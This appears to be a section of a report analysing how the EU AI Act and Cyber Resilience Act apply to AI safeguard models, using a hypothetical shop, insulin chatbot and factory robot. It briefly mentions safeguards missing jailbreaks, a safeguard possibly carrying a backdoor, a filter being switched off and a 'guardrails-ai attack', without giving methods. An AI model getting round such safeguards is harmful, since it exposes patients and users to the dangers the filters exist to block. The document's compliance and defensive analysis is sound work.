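Signing a model, recording its training and attesting to its tests are voluntary, but two European laws require some other records. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products, including software. Neither law has a category for safeguard models, so the duties depend on who supplied the model and what it is part of.

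*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to clarify definitions and postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

| From | Law | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models document them and publish a summary of the training content |
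| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Generators of images and similar material need adequate safeguards against sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk rules begin for sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties begin, including the SBOM |
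| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### The legal meaning of "safety component"

Under the AI Act, a safety component is a part of a product or AI system that has a "safety function" or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety, or property.

The original Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, did not define "safety function". Since July, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people's health, their safety or property. The supplier sets that purpose in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The supplier has much less control over the second test, which depends on what happens when the component fails.

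The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both tests. They are not binding and predate the amendment by two months, but the amendment adopted much of their reasoning. In one example, AI that makes a gas boiler more efficient has no safety function but is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The Commission counts missed detections and false alarms as failures, and serious psychological trauma as harm to health. It does not count reputational damage or purely financial loss.

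A safeguard that blocks instructions for self-harm or poison gas therefore fits the definition quite well. A filter that removes customers' addresses usually doesn't, because its purpose is to protect privacy.

For products, the high-risk rules apply to a component that meets the definition only if the product is covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act and needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure.

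### A shop, a hospital and a factory

Suppose the online shop from earlier sections uses Larkfield Guard to stop its assistant from explaining how to make poisonous gas. Larkfield Guard is probably a safety component, because the definition includes components of an AI system and this one protects health. But the shop has no duty under the high-risk rules to document it, because a shopping assistant is not a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, and selling household goods is not on the list of high-risk uses.

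If a company used the same assistant to screen job applicants, that use would make the whole system high-risk. The system's provider, the company that puts it on the market or into service under its own name, would have to document the safeguard as part of the system, whether or not the safeguard was a safety component.

A hospital chatbot might recommend insulin doses while a safeguard blocks dangerous ones. The safeguard passes both tests because its purpose is to protect patients and failing to block an overdose could kill one. Software that recommends doses would normally count as a medical device and need an outside assessment, so the high-risk rules would apply from August 2028. The Commission can relax individual requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where.

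The rules for factory machinery are different. Suppose a language model turns spoken instructions into movements of a robot arm, and a safeguard blocks movements that could hit someone. That safeguard is a safety component too, and the Commission's draft guidelines give a closely similar example, a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near. But the July amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adds them, a robot maker can't know exactly which documents it will need.

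Older systems may be exempt from these rules for years. A company that puts the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. If it replaced one safeguard with another after that date, it would have to decide whether the change was significant. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

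### A ban that depends on safeguards

One rule already applies to generative AI safeguards in any product. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures".

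The amendment's preamble lists examples of such measures, including prompt guardrails and content filters that work while the system is running. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

The provider therefore needs evidence that its filter works, but the ban doesn't require any particular record. A test record with the filter's hash, threshold and error rates would be good evidence, but a list of installed filters would be weak, because someone can switch one off, as happened at Anthropic.

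### The technical file for a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system has to write its technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents. For a safeguard inside the insulin chatbot, the relevant items are:

- which pre-trained models or tools from other companies the provider used, and how it changed them
- where the training data came from, how the developers selected it and how they labelled it
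- how the provider tested the system, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- how accurate the system is, and its foreseeable risks
- changes to the system over its lifetime

The documentation the annex requires covers more of a safeguard's history than most model cards do, including labelling procedures, which gpt-oss-safeguard's published report omits. But the annex doesn't mention hashes, so a provider could describe a test accurately without identifying the file it tested. The documentation goes to regulators and assessors, not to the public, so a patient who wanted to know which safeguard was in the chatbot would have no right to read it.

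Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may supply the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and assessors must accept.

### The supplier's written agreement

The insulin chatbot's maker can't describe Larkfield Guard's training data without Larkfield's help. Article 25(4) of the AI Act is meant to address this problem, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

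The duty covers any component of a high-risk system, including safeguards that don't meet the definition of a safety component. The July amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply, which removed any doubt that the duty covers safeguards delivered as weights. It also made breaches punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

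The article leaves the details of the agreement to the two companies. The chatbot's maker should ask for the hashes, the error rates at a stated threshold, the labelling instructions and a promise to announce changes. It should also ask for the name of the broker that sold the conversations in Dataset B to Larkfield. Larkfield's contract with the broker forbids it to disclose the name, and the Act's preamble suggests that suppliers needn't give up trade secrets. The maker might then have to leave a gap in its file or choose another safeguard. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between makers and suppliers.

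### The exception for free and open-source components

Suppliers do not need an agreement if they make a component available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

WildGuard probably qualifies because it has an Apache licence and classifies prompts and answers instead of performing general tasks. It is less clear whether gpt-oss-safeguard does. It has the same licence, but OpenAI built it from a general-purpose model and tested it as a chatbot, although OpenAI advises against that use. A regulator could reasonably decide that it is still a general-purpose model. Llama Guard may not qualify because Meta's licence requires the very largest companies to ask for permission, and that condition may prevent the licence from counting as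 free and open-source.

Suppliers who earn money from a component also can't use the exception, unless the transaction is between very small companies, according to a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*. Publishing a component in an open repository doesn't count as earning money from it. If Larkfield gave its weights away but sold technical support for them, it would probably lose the exception and need written agreements.

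The exception covers the supplier but not the company that uses the component. A medical device maker that downloads WildGuard still has to complete its technical file, and Ai2 has no duty to answer its questions. The device maker could find most of the information it needs in the published paper and dataset. If a safeguard's developer had published little, the device maker would have to leave much of the section on training data empty.

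The EU AI Act treats the base model more strictly than the safeguard built from it. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content even if the model is open, because an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data (Recital 104). An open licence for a safeguard has the same limitation, but a company that fine-tunes a narrow classifier from an open model may not have to publish a summary of its own.

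### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to computer programs. From December 2027, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the manufacturer chose directly. A company that built the 48-project system described by Cesarano and Monperrus could perhaps meet this minimum with 48 entries and leave out the thousands of packages those projects depend on. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, but regulators can ask for it.

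The reporting duty already applies, including to products that were on the market before it began. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by an Italian company that sells compliance tools, sets out the deadlines for a vulnerability that attackers are using:

1. an early warning within 24 hours
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available

For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. If the guardrails-ai attack had happened after 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that had shipped version 0.10.1 in a connected product would probably have had to send a warning within a day of finding out. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a safeguard misses a new jailbreak, because the duty concerns security flaws, and a filter that fails to recognise a harmful question may not have one in the usual sense.

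The law does not cover volunteers who write open-source software. It places lighter duties on stewards, which are organisations that give long-term support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with authorities, but they do not face fines. A manufacturer that builds on open-source code remains fully responsible for the finished product.

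### Model weights published on their own

Weights published without code probably don't fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. The law defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, explains that code generally means either instructions that a processor executes or statements in a programming language. A safetensors file contains neither, since it holds numbers that a separate program reads.

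This is an inference from the definition. A regulator could argue that a model's weights determine the program's behavior as much as its code does, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

Publishers rarely release weights alone. A typical repository also contains a prompt template and perhaps a loading script, which is clearly software, and some weight formats can carry code that runs when the file opens. But the Commission doesn't consider sharing free and open-source code in a public repository to be placing it on the market, so most people who publish a safeguard this way would have no duties under the Act.

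But if a manufacturer builds the weights into a connected product, the whole product falls under the law, and the manufacturer has to assess its security risks. The law also requires an SBOM, which is a list of software components. If weights are not software, a manufacturer could list the program that runs Larkfield Guard and leave out Larkfield Guard itself. The G7's voluntary list has fields for the model, but the law doesn't require manufacturers to use it.

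### Software of unknown provenance

Makers of medical devices have dealt with components of uncertain origin for decades. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls them SOUP, short for "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. Almost all downloaded AI safeguards fit the first description.

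The standard dates from 2006, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) amended it in 2015. The IEC has also been preparing a second edition, so manufacturers should check which edition their regulator accepts. Under the amended 2006 edition, a manufacturer may use SOUP if it follows several steps:

| Step | Ordinary software library | Larkfield Guard in the insulin chatbot |
|---|---|---|
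| Identify the component | Name, maker and version | The same, plus hashes of the weights, template and policy |
| State what it must do, and how well | Convert units correctly | Block dangerous doses, with a maximum miss rate at a set threshold |
| State what it needs to run | Operating system, memory | Tokenizer, numerical precision, serving software |
| Review its published faults | Read the maker's bug list | No comparable list exists |
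| Reassess it after every change | Read the release notes, repeat tests | Repeat the whole test |

The first step applies to all medical software, and the next three apply when a failure could injure someone. Some downloads fail at identification. For example, nobody could confidently name the maker of the llamas-community upload.

The review of known faults does not work for a trained model. If the maker of an ordinary library reports that version 2.3 miscalculates dates in leap years, the device manufacturer can check whether its product uses that function and avoid it. If Larkfield Guard misses 18% of harmful prompts, its mistakes are spread over an enormous number of possible inputs, and neither Larkfield nor anyone else can list them. It would be useful for Larkfield to publish broad weaknesses, such as poor results in Hindi or on very long texts, but a manufacturer couldn't assume that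 the model works on everything not listed. Retraining the model to correct one weakness can also cause new mistakes, so a list for version 1.2 might not be accurate for version 1.3.

Testing can partly replace the missing list. If a safeguard misses a share p of dangerous prompts, the chance that it catches all of n independent test prompts is

(1 − p)^n.

A safeguard that misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous prompts has about a 5% chance of missing none in a test of 3,000. A manufacturer that tested 3,000 such prompts and found no misses could therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1 in 1,000. This holds only for prompts like those in the test, and safeguards in Young's study did far worse on a new set.

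Under the standard, manufacturers can also deal with uncertainty by limiting the harm a failure can cause. When they decide how strict their development process must be, they assume that the software will fail and assess how badly it could hurt someone. They can then add protection outside the software. For the insulin chatbot, a separate device could enforce a fixed maximum dose, or a nurse could confirm each recommendation. Either would protect patients even if Larkfield Guard had a backdoor.

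Under this approach, the manufacturer can accept a component without knowing how it was trained, as long as something else limits the harm. This suits a machine whose danger can be measured, for example as a dose or a speed. It helps less with a general chatbot, where the output is the harmful text and no fixed limit can separate it from a harmless answer. The operator could add a second safeguard, but it may share training data with the first and miss the same prompts.

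### The argument over compulsory records

EU legislators argue that records should be compulsory because a company can't answer for a system if its suppliers won't explain their parts. The gaps in the seven safeguard publishers' disclosures support this argument, because an open licence doesn't oblige anyone to describe training data.

noze makes a more practical argument for starting an SBOM well before the deadline: a company can't report an exploited component within 24 hours if it doesn't know which components it has. It warns that for companies without such an inventory "the 2027 SBOM will be archaeology". The firm sells software that generates SBOMs, but the guardrails-ai attack supports its point.

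Opponents worry most about small open-source developers. Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, raised the problem soon after legislators agreed on the AI Act, in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (Castro, 2024). Many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models, and Castro notes that policymakers were also concerned about the effect on these companies. The European Union has since conceded part of the argument about cost. In the preamble to the July amendment, it admits that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected" and blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

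The EU has tried to protect small developers through exceptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four in the AI Act, including one for component suppliers. That exception depends on the licence and on whether the supplier earns money from the component, not on the supplier's size. A company as large as NVIDIA could qualify for a free safeguard, while a two-person firm that sold support for its own model to a hospital might not. If the aim is to spare developers who can't afford the paperwork, a limit based on size would work better.

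The other objection is that compulsory records produce paperwork that nobody verifies. Friedman makes a similar complaint about unused SBOMs. The AI Act is open to this criticism because providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses. Even an outside body that reads the technical file depends on what the supplier wrote about the training data, so it could easily miss an omission such as Larkfield's Dataset C.

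The risk of a fine or a lawsuit can still deter suppliers from knowingly making false statements, as with the supplier contracts that Friedman and Leiserson propose. It works less well against honest mistakes, because suppliers don't know they are making them.

The two objections are stronger for some records than for others. A volunteer can publish the hashes of a model's files and the threshold used in its tests within minutes, and anyone with the files can check the hashes. A full history of the training data takes far more work to compile, and outsiders usually can't check it without seeing the data. The AI Act requires the history for high-risk systems but doesn't mention the hashes.
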